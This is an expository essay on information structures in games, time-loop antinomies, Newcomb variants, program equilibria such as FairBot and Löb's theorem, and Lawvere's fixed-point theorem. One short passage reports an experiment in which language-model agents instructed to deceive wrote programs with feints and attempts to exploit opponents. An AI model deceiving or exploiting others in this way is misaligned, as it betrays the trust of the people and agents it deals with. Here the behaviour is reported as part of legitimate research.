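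The result is closely related to the theorem that nothing in a Cartesian frame is both observable and controllable. We can turn any finite playable game into a frame for one of its agents. The rows are that agent's strategies, and each column combines a state of Nature with a strategy for everyone else. Because the game is playable, each cell has exactly one entry.

Anything the agent knows when it acts is observable in this frame. Suppose the agent knows whether S holds. For any two strategies, it also has the combined strategy "the first if S, otherwise the second". If the combined strategy leads to a configuration in S, the first strategy prescribes the same action there, so that configuration also solves the equations for the first strategy. Those equations have only one solution, so the first strategy leads to the same configuration as the combined one. The same reasoning applies to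 the second strategy if the configuration is not in S.

An observable property has the same value throughout each column, so an agent's choice of strategy never changes what it knows when it acts. Heymann and colleagues also prove this directly. A player can still affect what their later agents know, as Yosef does when he picks the first digit of the binary number.

A loop of information can have no consistent solution, or it can have several. Physicists who study time travel call the first problem the grandfather antinomy and the second the information antinomy. *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention* (Baumeler and Tselentis, 2020) illustrates both. In the grandfather antinomy, a robot travels into the past and dismantles its younger self, so it never makes the trip. In the information antinomy, someone wakes to find a book containing the proof of a long-standing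 mathematical problem, and later travels back to leave the book by the bed. This story doesn't contradict itself, but nobody worked out the proof, and the book could just as consistently have contained a different one.

In Baumeler and Tselentis's model of a loop, each party receives an input that depends on everyone's outputs, and chooses its own output by any rule. They show that if some choice of rules has no consistent outcome, another choice has several, and vice versa. Their proof removes one party at a time by fixing its rule, which leaves a smaller loop with the same number of consistent outcomes. When only one party is left, its input must be constant, since otherwise it could choose a rule with no consistent outcome or one with several.

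*Nonclassicality in correlations without causal order* (2023) doesn't discuss Witsenhausen, but its inputs and rules correspond to information and strategies in a finite game. It characterises the loops that are free of both problems as those with a unique fixed point for every choice of rules, which is the definition of playability. We need to check only half of that definition, because if every choice of rules has at least one fixed point, then none has more than one, and vice versa.

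### Games that have an order

Witsenhausen calls a game causal if we can give every configuration an order of agents in which who acts next, and what that agent knows, depends only on Nature and on earlier agents' actions. The order can differ between configurations. Suppose a coin toss determines which of Hume's farmers decides first, and the other sees both the coin and the decision. Each farmer's information depends on the other's action for one result of the toss, so the two results need different orders.

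Every causal game is playable. Whoever acts first knows at most the state of Nature, so their strategy determines their action. This settles who acts second and what they know, which determines the second action, and so on until everybody has acted. A game tree has the order built in, so the question of playability doesn't arise. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) draws a similar contrast between Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which have a fixed order, and Witsenhausen's model, where whether an order exists depends on the agents' information.

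*Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) gives a step-by-step test of whether a loop without chance events is causal. The first step is to find a party whose input is the same whatever the others do. If there isn't one, nobody can go first and the loop isn't causal. Otherwise, the test fixes that party's output in each possible way and repeats on the remaining parties.

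With two agents, every playable game is causal. If each agent's information depended on the other's action in some state of Nature, one could copy the other while the other did the opposite, and the game would have no solution. So in every state, at least one agent learns nothing about the other's action and can go first.

### Clapping hands

With three agents, a game can be playable without being causal. Witsenhausen constructed an example, which Heymann and colleagues illustrate with a story. Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a circular table with their eyes closed. Each reaches either left with the left hand or right with the right hand. If two people's hands touch, the third hears a clap. Each person's choice of hand can depend on whether they hear one.

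Write 1 for reaching one way round the table, from Alice towards Bob, from Bob towards Carol, or from Carol towards Alice. Write 0 for reaching the other way. Bob's and Carol's hands touch if Bob plays 1 and Carol plays 0, and Alice then hears them. There are eight configurations:

| Alice | Bob | Carol | Who hears a clap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Alice |
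| 0 | 1 | 1 | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Carol |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Carol |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

A strategy names one action for silence and one for a clap, so each person has four strategies and there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. To find the outcome of any combination, we start with what each person would do in silence. If all three would reach the same way, nobody hears a clap and those actions are the outcome. Otherwise exactly one person hears a clap, and we replace that person's action with the one they planned for a clap. That person still hears the clap, because the other two produced it, and nobody else hears one, because no row of the table has more than one listener. The new configuration therefore solves the equations.

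There can't be another solution. In any solution, everyone who hears nothing does what they planned for silence. If Carol hears a clap, Alice's and Bob's plans for silence must make their hands touch, and similarly for the other two listeners. If nobody hears a clap, all three plans for silence must be the same. In each of the table's eight rows, exactly one of these four conditions holds.

For example, suppose Alice plays 1 in silence and 0 after a clap, while Bob and Carol each play 0 in silence and 1 after a clap. If all three heard silence, they would play 1, 0, 0. Alice's and Bob's hands would touch, so Carol would hear a clap and play 1. The outcome is 1, 0, 1, and only Carol hears a clap.

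However, the game can't start. Alice can't act until she knows whether Bob's and Carol's hands will touch, Bob is waiting for Carol and Alice, and Carol is waiting for Alice and Bob. Silence doesn't help, because it might only mean that the others haven't acted yet. The calculation above avoids this by letting Carol put out one hand and then change her mind, but in the game she acts only once.

The clapping-hands game has a normal form, with 64 cells and one outcome in each, because a referee who collected everyone's strategies in advance could work out the result. But it has no game tree in which the players learn about claps before they act, so nobody could play it in any order. The normal form doesn't show this problem, and neither do Cartesian frames. In Alice's frame, she observes whether Bob and Carol clap, just as the second farmer observes whether the first has helped.

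Heymann and colleagues regard such cases as pathological and use causality to exclude them. Physicists are more interested in them, because general relativity appears to allow causal loops. Baumeler and Tselentis point out that the two antinomies can't rule out all such loops, since examples like this one produce neither. *Paradox-free classical non-causality* calls loops "without global past" if nobody's input is constant. Other non-causal loops are partly ordered. For instance, a fourth person might act first and decide whether the other three play the clapping game.

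### Deadlock and static problems

Engineers know this problem as deadlock, in which every part of a system is waiting for another. A system is free of deadlock if, for every combination of strategies and every state of Nature, the agents can act in some order in which no action depends on a later one. Andersland and Teneketzis (1992), in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, identified a property of the agents' information that is necessary and sufficient for avoiding deadlock. They suggested that their results also show which finite games have an extensive form. In some of their examples, a strategy that lets the order vary does better than every strategy that keeps to a fixed order.

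Deadlock can depend on chance. One standard example amounts to the clapping-hands game with a coin toss that determines whether the players can hear anything. If they can't, all three can act at once, but if claps are audible, nobody can act.

Under causality, which agent acts next can depend only on what has already happened. Causality rules out deadlock, but it was not clear in general whether freedom from deadlock implied causality. *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* (Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel, 2022, revised 2025) shows that the two conditions are essentially equivalent. For any system without deadlock, one can construct a causal system in which every original strategy is still available and has the same cost.

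The method uses imaginary agents, defined by when they act instead of who they are. In the version of Hume's game with a coin toss, they are "whoever decides first" and "whoever decides second". These agents have a fixed order, which the real farmers lack. The real agents don't need to know their place in the order, as long as a hypothetical umpire could work it out.

Mrani-Zentar and colleagues then remove the sequence altogether. In a static problem, nobody's action affects what anybody else observes. Under a continuity condition, they can turn any causal problem into a static one with the same expected cost for every combination of strategies. The condition requires a fixed probability distribution for each observation that can replace the real one whatever the agents have done. It always holds if each agent has finitely or countably many possible observations.

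To apply this to the farmers, we hide the first farmer's decision from the second and toss a fair coin to choose whether the second sees "helped" or "refused". (The paper is about teams that share a single cost, but the arithmetic also works for each farmer's payoff.) We double both payoffs if the message is true and set both to 0 if it is false. Suppose the first farmer cooperates and the second plans to copy. Half the time the message is "helped", the second farmer cooperates, and each gets 2 × 1 = 2. The other half of the time each gets 0. The average is 1, as in the original game. The same calculation works for every other combination of strategies, because the true message always has probability one half and its payoffs are doubled.

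This reduction is useful because backward induction is difficult when the order of moves varies. Once a problem is known to have a static version, learning algorithms designed for static problems can search for good strategies, even if nobody has written out the new costs. The static version has the same payoffs as the original but different information. The second farmer now sees a coin toss instead of the neighbour's decision, and the sequence is preserved only in the scoring rule.

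A game that is playable but not causal may also have a static version, but its new costs depend on the agents' strategies, so the reduction is much less useful. Andersland proposed another way to remove a variable order, and it also requires freedom from deadlock. An extra agent acts first and simulates what the others will do, and the reward is zero if their actions are incompatible with the simulation.

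### A transparent box

We can now write down the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The analysis that follows is a derivation from Witsenhausen's definitions, not a published result. Let the player and the predictor be two agents. She knows whether the million-dollar box is full, and the predictor knows how many boxes she takes. Each agent's information depends on the other's action, so the game isn't playable. (With an opaque box, she knows nothing about the prediction when she acts, so she can go first.)

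Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when she takes one box. If she always takes one, the box is full, and if she always takes both, it is empty. Her other two strategies depend on what she sees:

- *Take one box if it is full and both if it is empty.* There are two outcomes. In one, the box is full and she takes it alone. In the other, it is empty and she takes both. Both fit the rules, and nothing in the game determines whether she leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000.
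- *Take both boxes if it is full and one if it is empty.* There is no outcome. If the box is full, she takes both, so it should have been empty. If it is empty, she takes one, so it should have been full.

These are the information antinomy and the grandfather antinomy, and as Baumeler and Tselentis's theorem requires, the same loop allows both. Making the predictor fallible doesn't help with the contrarian strategy. A full box means that the predictor expected her to take one, and an empty box means that it expected her to take both, so she proves it wrong every time. No predictor that forecasts one definite action could be right about her 99% of the time. (Forecasts that are themselves probabilities are a different matter, as they were for the copier and the contrarian.)

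If we treat the predictor as a mechanism instead of an agent, the player is the only agent left. The state of the box is then a function of her own action, so seeing the box gives her self-information. We could make the game playable by allowing her only the two strategies that ignore the box, but then seeing it would have no effect on her choice.

Published versions of the problem avoid the loop by changing what the predictor responds to. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the million is in the box if and only if the predictor expects the player to take one box upon seeing it there. The prediction is therefore about one part of her strategy, and not about what she ends up doing. If the predictor is always right, each strategy has exactly one outcome:

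| Strategy | Box | She takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always one** | Full | One | $1,000,000 |
| **Always both** | Empty | Both | $1,000 |
| **One if full, both if empty** | Full | One | $1,000,000 |
| **Both if full, one if empty** | Empty | One | $0 |

As a Cartesian frame, this is a table with four rows and one column. "Always one" ensures that the box is full, and "always both" prevents it. The player therefore controls the box's contents and, by the disjointness theorem, can't also observe them.

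The last row shows why. Its strategy sounds like the conditional option "always both if the box is full, otherwise always one", which she would need in order to observe the box. Under the definition, this option must lead to the same world as "always one" whenever the box is empty. But "always one" leads to a full box, while her strategy leads to an empty one, from which she takes nothing, so it isn't the conditional option. She can respond to the box's contents, but her choice of strategy also changes them.

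Seeing inside the box can still increase an agent's winnings. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that followers of functional decision theory do better here than in the original problem, because they can take the $1,000 when they find the other box empty. If the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, an agent that takes one box when it sees the $1,000,000 and both when it doesn't earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average, compared with $990,000 for an agent that always takes one box.

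The difficulty is in carrying out the plan. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares how three agents would act on seeing a full box. The causal and evidential agents would take both boxes, because they reason that this yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves that box empty for them. The functional agent takes only the full box, as she would if it were opaque, and gets the million.

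We can put this version into Witsenhausen's model by giving the player two agents. One picks a strategy, the predictor learns which, and the other looks at the box and acts. This game is causal, and therefore playable. But a prediction based on the strategy may be wrong if the later agent is free to depart from it, and if she isn't free to do so, she makes no decision when she looks at the box.

We can't avoid this by letting the predictor know the player's strategy, because information in this model is about configurations, which contain actions but not strategies. When the box is empty, the configuration doesn't record what the player would have done if the box had been full. The predictor could find this out by showing a simulated player a full box and watching what she does. The simulated player would act first, the predictor second and the real player last, so there would be no loop.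 But as with Gilboa's two agents on the highway, we would have to add a rule that the player and her simulation use the same strategy.

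## Players that can read each other's programs

In Witsenhausen's model, an agent can know what another agent does, but not what it would have done in other circumstances. A program's source code specifies both. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other players' code as input and chooses that player's move. A program equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998).

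Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a program game is itself a normal-form game. Its rows and columns are programs, and the entry in each cell comes from running the two programs on each other. The table includes the original game, because a player can submit a program that ignores its input and always makes the same move. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium.

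Self-reference enters with programs that use their input. Suppose "Copy" runs the other program to find out what it does against Copy, and then does the same. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, the table is:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Always defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
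| **Copy** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no result |

When Copy plays Copy, each program simulates the other endlessly, so neither produces a move. The same happens when Copy plays a program that simulates its opponent and does the opposite. Witsenhausen's equations have two solutions, or fixed points, in the first case and none in the second. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, look for the fixed points directly instead of running the programs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that this doesn't give a program a definite move when there are several fixed points or none.

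The modeller can fill the gap by adding a rule. Oesterheld suggests treating a program that never halts as if it had defected, which gives two copiers 0 each. Duclaux and colleagues allow only programs that all halt against one another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), however, leave the payoffs undefined in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Players can also avoid the gap by writing programs that halt against each other.

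### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It never loops forever, because it compares the two texts without running either. It can produce its own text for the comparison by storing a template of itself that contains a blank, then filling the blank with the template.

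Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 1 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so neither player can gain by switching.

This only works if the programs' texts match exactly. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 49), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These programs defect against each other, and so would two copies of the same program if one had an extra space. Players can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but they probably won't write the same one independently.

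Programs that look for less exact signs of friendliness can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which several programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs once we encode the programs as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

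When FairBot meets FairBot, both programs cooperate. This result is less obvious. Each program's decision seems to depend on the other's, so one expects both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this case, and all of them first gave the wrong answer.

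The reason is Löb's theorem. If arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", written □P → P, then arithmetic proves P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.
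2. If □A and □B, then A and B. This combines the two halves of step 1.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then □A and □B, because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B. This follows from steps 2 and 3.

Step 4 has the form □P → P, where P is "A and B". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each search therefore finds a proof, and both programs cooperate.

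The theorem's proof depends on a self-referential sentence L, constructed by a standard technique to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. Arithmetic can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, so it can prove P. P then follows from the assumption that □P → P. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and P follows.

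It follows that arithmetic can prove □P → P, a statement of trust in its own proofs of P, only when it can already prove P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to "arithmetic never proves 0 = 1", so an arithmetic that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

Two FairBots resemble two players who each copy the other's move, for whom mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules. The FairBots cooperate because cooperation is the move that requires a proof. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, defects against itself by the same argument.

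A copier and a contrarian also get a definite result if they search for proofs. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (2024), a LessWrong post by the user StrivingForLegibility, describes a ContrarianBot that defects if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise cooperates. To prove that ContrarianBot will cooperate, FairBot would have to prove that ContrarianBot's search will fail. The failure of an unlimited search can't be proved in arithmetic, because every search would succeed if arithmetic were inconsistent. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. ContrarianBot finds no proof either, so it cooperates. The loop is broken because ContrarianBot's cooperation is true but can't be proved. FairBot gets 2 and ContrarianBot gets −1, even though FairBot was meant to match its opponent's move.

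Barasz and colleagues show that a game between any two programs has a well-defined result if both programs decide only by what they can prove about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler programs. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots cooperate with each other even when they are written in different languages.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, since it may have to show that the opponent's own proof search fails. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

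### Proofs of limited length

As described so far, FairBot isn't a real program, because no general procedure can determine whether a statement is provable. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters, so it always halts. Löb's theorem no longer applies directly, so Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length. Two such FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ, and defect if the limits are too small for them to complete any proof.

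Duclaux and colleagues have now put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled what happens when FairBot meets the program that defects only on proof of defection. FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

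Some cells are still unknown. One involves an opponent that defects if FairBot would cooperate with an unconditional defector, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot wouldn't, so this opponent cooperates with FairBot. But to prove this within k characters, FairBot has to prove that its own k-character search against the unconditional defector fails. A proof that this finite search fails always exists, but it may be longer than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues tie this case to an open question about how long a proof in arithmetic must be to show that arithmetic has no short contradiction. The cell has a definite entry for every k, but nobody knows what it is when k is large.

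### Simulations that end

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld repaired Copy by adding randomness. The new program, a grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against the grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of simulations. At each link, the program has probability ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The probability of exactly n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ × ε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.01, the average is 99, and the chance of needing more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The chance that the chain never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty.

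This is an equilibrium if ε isn't too large. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the opponent's expected payoff is

2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below one half, this is highest at q = 1, where it equals 1. The opponent can't gain by behaving well only in the simulation, because its program receives the same input there as in the real game.

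Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The chain of simulations is like a repeated game played within a single move.

Here is how the three programs perform when ε is 0.01, with the row program's expected payoff first:

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | Grounded FairBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
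|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.02, −0.01 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | −0.01, 0.02 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −0.01, 0.02 |

FairBot and grounded FairBot work differently but cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it is provable that grounded FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, grounded FairBot does too, either by chance or by copying FairBot. So if grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem it follows that its cooperation is provable.

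Simulation works even on programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. But the chain of simulations gets longer as ε gets smaller, and most of the computation is repetition. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random without running it.

Grounded FairBot also fails to exploit unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld is less sure than Barasz and colleagues that this is a fault. An opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. Defecting against the first could then cause the second to defect.

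### Which outcomes can last

Program equilibria can sustain much more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, the usual name in game theory for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium exactly when they meet two conditions:

- The players could produce them in the original game, randomising independently.
- Each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible to their strategies.

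Tennenholtz's result restricts the programs so that they always halt. The proof generalises CliqueBot. Each program plays its part in the agreed outcome if the other programs are the agreed ones, and otherwise punishes whoever deviated.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 0. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time. Row expects 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and Column expects 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Both payoffs are above 0, so this arrangement can be an equilibrium. If Column cooperated only 40% of the time, Row would expect −0.2 and would do better by always defecting.

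Cooper and colleagues asked whether simulation can achieve the same range without relying on exact copies. With three players, the simulations in Oesterheld's program can multiply without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is below one half.

Simulating one opponent at random avoids the explosion but can lose necessary information. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is a defection, that result doesn't show whether player 2 defected unprovoked or to punish player 3, so the program can't determine which of them to punish.

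The solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it chooses its move without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list, so each simulation starts closer to the number below ε. Every program can simulate all the others, and the simulations never nest deeper than the original count. With this shared list, simulation can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

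Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs without shared random numbers can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes they can achieve is an open question. But a folk theorem does hold for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example is one of these games, since a player's payoff is −1 for their own cooperation plus 2 for the other's.

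A folk theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a library of eight programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. They found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. (For the cells that depend on the open question about proof lengths, they assumed that the proof is too long. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.)

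### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84.2% with every name in the code scrambled.

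In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Each of ten runs had ten rounds of programming, and before each new round the agents could read their opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive wrote programs with feints and attempts at exploitation, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Because the agents could revise their code after reading their opponent's, the experiment was both a game between programs and a repeated game between programmers.

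### The loop and the table

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* orders decisions by information instead of by clock time. When two players each make a decision, there may be no way for either to respond to the other's decision, only one may be able to, or both may try to. A game tree can represent the first two cases but not the third, which is the loop that two FairBots are in.

According to the post, this loop differs from a Nash equilibrium, although both are fixed points. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who learned the other's move would have no reason to change their own, but players needn't know each other's moves when they choose. FairBot, by contrast, chooses its move based on what it has proved about the other player's move.

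StrivingForLegibility extends the argument to cases where only one of two games is played. Suppose a coin toss decides which game Alice's and Bob's programs play. After heads, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. Cooperating costs $100 and gives the other player $200. After tails, they read each other's code and divide $1,000. Alice's program can work out what Bob's would have done after heads, and demand $200 more of the $1,000 if Bob's would have defected. Defecting gains Bob $100 after heads and loses him $200 after tails, so he does better with a program that cooperates. Dividing the money therefore works as if it came after the Prisoner's Dilemma.

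A related post by Abramdemski (2018) is titled *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*. "Logical time" is the order of reasoning that Garrabrant wanted for an agent that receives a proof about itself. Grounded FairBot is an example because its one move depends on a series of earlier moves that exist only as steps in a calculation.

The people who write the programs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, so they are playing an ordinary simultaneous game. A sceptic can therefore reply that the programs read each other inside the cells of that game's payoff matrix. This is correct, and the literature mostly accepts it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes program games as a way to analyse a decision from the standpoint of the principals who design the policies.

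Cooperation requires each program's behaviour to be visible to the other. Choosing in advance is not enough, because players in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma could also submit their moves in advance, and they would still defect. Duclaux and colleagues show this by varying how much information each program receives about the other. If each player can always change what their program does without changing the information the other program receives, the equilibria without randomisation lead to exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. For example, if a program is told only how its opponent behaves on certain test inputs, and the real game is not among them, the opponent can pass the tests and then defect.

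The sceptic's point is stronger when applied to what a program should do once it is running. If FairBot has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, defecting would seem to raise its payoff by 1, just as taking both boxes seems to gain $1,000 for a player who sees a full transparent box. But if FairBot were written to defect at this point, there would have been no proof to find. Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for such programs, because they act after the inspection that rewards them for acting that way. The table can't establish this, because its players are the programmers. A causal theorist who expects to face FairBot can submit FairBot herself, because her choice of code affects how the other program responds.

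The table still assumes that the programmers choose independently, so it can't determine which program they should submit if the programmers are exact replicas of each other.

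## Fixed points: agents that model each other and themselves

FairBot tries to match its opponent's move, but it defects against ContrarianBot, which cooperates. Could any agent match every opponent? More generally, could a collection of agents include one for every way of responding to its members? A theorem that the mathematician William Lawvere published in 1969 shows when no such collection can exist.

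### The missing row

The table below shows how three Prisoner's Dilemma programs play against each other. C means the row program cooperates, and D means it defects.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C |
| **Always defect** | D | D | D |
| **CliqueBot** | D | D | C |

The diagonal (C, D, C) shows what each program does against a copy of itself. Swapping C and D gives D, C, D. This is a possible way to respond to the three programs, but no row contains it, because it differs from every row at the diagonal. We could add a fourth program that responds this way, but the table would then have a fourth column too. The opposite of the new diagonal would still be missing, because a program in the table that responded that way would have to do the opposite of what it does against itself.

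To state the general result, let A be a set of agents, B a set of possible acts, and E(a, x) the act of agent a against agent x. Suppose that every function from A to B is the row of some agent. Then every function g from B to itself has a fixed point. The proof, as Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, sets it out, takes three steps:

1. Define a response h by h(x) = g(E(x, x)). That is, look up what x does against itself and apply g.
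2. By assumption, h is the row of some agent a, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Let x be a itself. Then E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

If the only acts are cooperating and defecting, the function that swaps them has no fixed point. So no set of agents, finite or infinite, contains every response to its own members. Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members follows in the same way. If we could pair each member a with a subset so that every subset was used, we could read "a cooperates with x" as "x belongs to the subset paired with a" and reach the same contradiction.

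Higuchi notes that, for ordinary sets, the theorem's assumption can hold only if there is exactly one possible act. The theorem is more interesting when it is restricted to certain functions, such as computable or continuous ones. The agents then need to include only the permitted responses, and the theorem guarantees fixed points only for permitted functions g. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* lists the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem among its instances, along with positive results such as the fixed-point operators that make recursion possible in the lambda calculus, a simple model of programming.

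### Cooperating with a probability

Suppose each agent now chooses a probability of cooperating, and only continuous responses are allowed, so that a small change in the opponent makes a small change in the response. Swapping the two acts then has a fixed point at one half, as it did for the copier and the contrarian. More generally, every continuous function g from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is the one-dimensional case of a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. The difference g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 for some p in [0, 1]. Continuity is essential, since "cooperate if p is below one half, otherwise defect" has no fixed point.

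Lawvere's theorem therefore no longer rules out a complete collection of agents, but that doesn't prove that one exists. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space X (a set with a notion of closeness) with a continuous function from X onto [0, 1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. Each point of X is an agent, and the function gives the agent's policy, meaning its probability of cooperating with each agent in X. "Onto" means that every continuous policy belongs to some agent. This is called the converse Lawvere problem because Lawvere's theorem goes from such a function to fixed points, while here we know the fixed points exist and want to find the function.

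A positive answer would also connect two families of theorems, because with a suitable X, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow from Lawvere's. Lawvere's argument underlies Cantor's theorem, Gödel's theorem and the cooperation of two FairBots, while Brouwer's theorem and its relatives are used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

The answer is no for two variants of the problem. In the first, the acts form a circle, like compass directions, and a quarter turn is a continuous function with no fixed point. In the second, the function from agents to policies must be one-to-one with a continuous inverse. Sam Eisenstat showed that Lawvere's proof would then give every g a fixed point that varied continuously with g. This is impossible when g adds a small amount t to every probability, stopping at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative,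 so it has to jump as t passes through zero.

A commenter on the post pointed out that continuity can prevent agents from playing best responses. In Matching Pennies, the best response to an opponent who shows heads with probability p jumps between heads and tails as p passes one half. If X contains opponents whose fixed probability of heads varies smoothly, no agent in X can play a best response to all of them.

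### An agent that always matches and one that never does

Suppose such a space exists, and let f_A(B) be the probability that A cooperates with B. For any agent B, consider the policy of cooperating with each opponent C with probability f_C(B). Some agent B′ has this policy. B′ matches how opponents treat B, but they may treat B′ differently. An agent B matches how opponents treat B itself only if B′ and B are the same agent.

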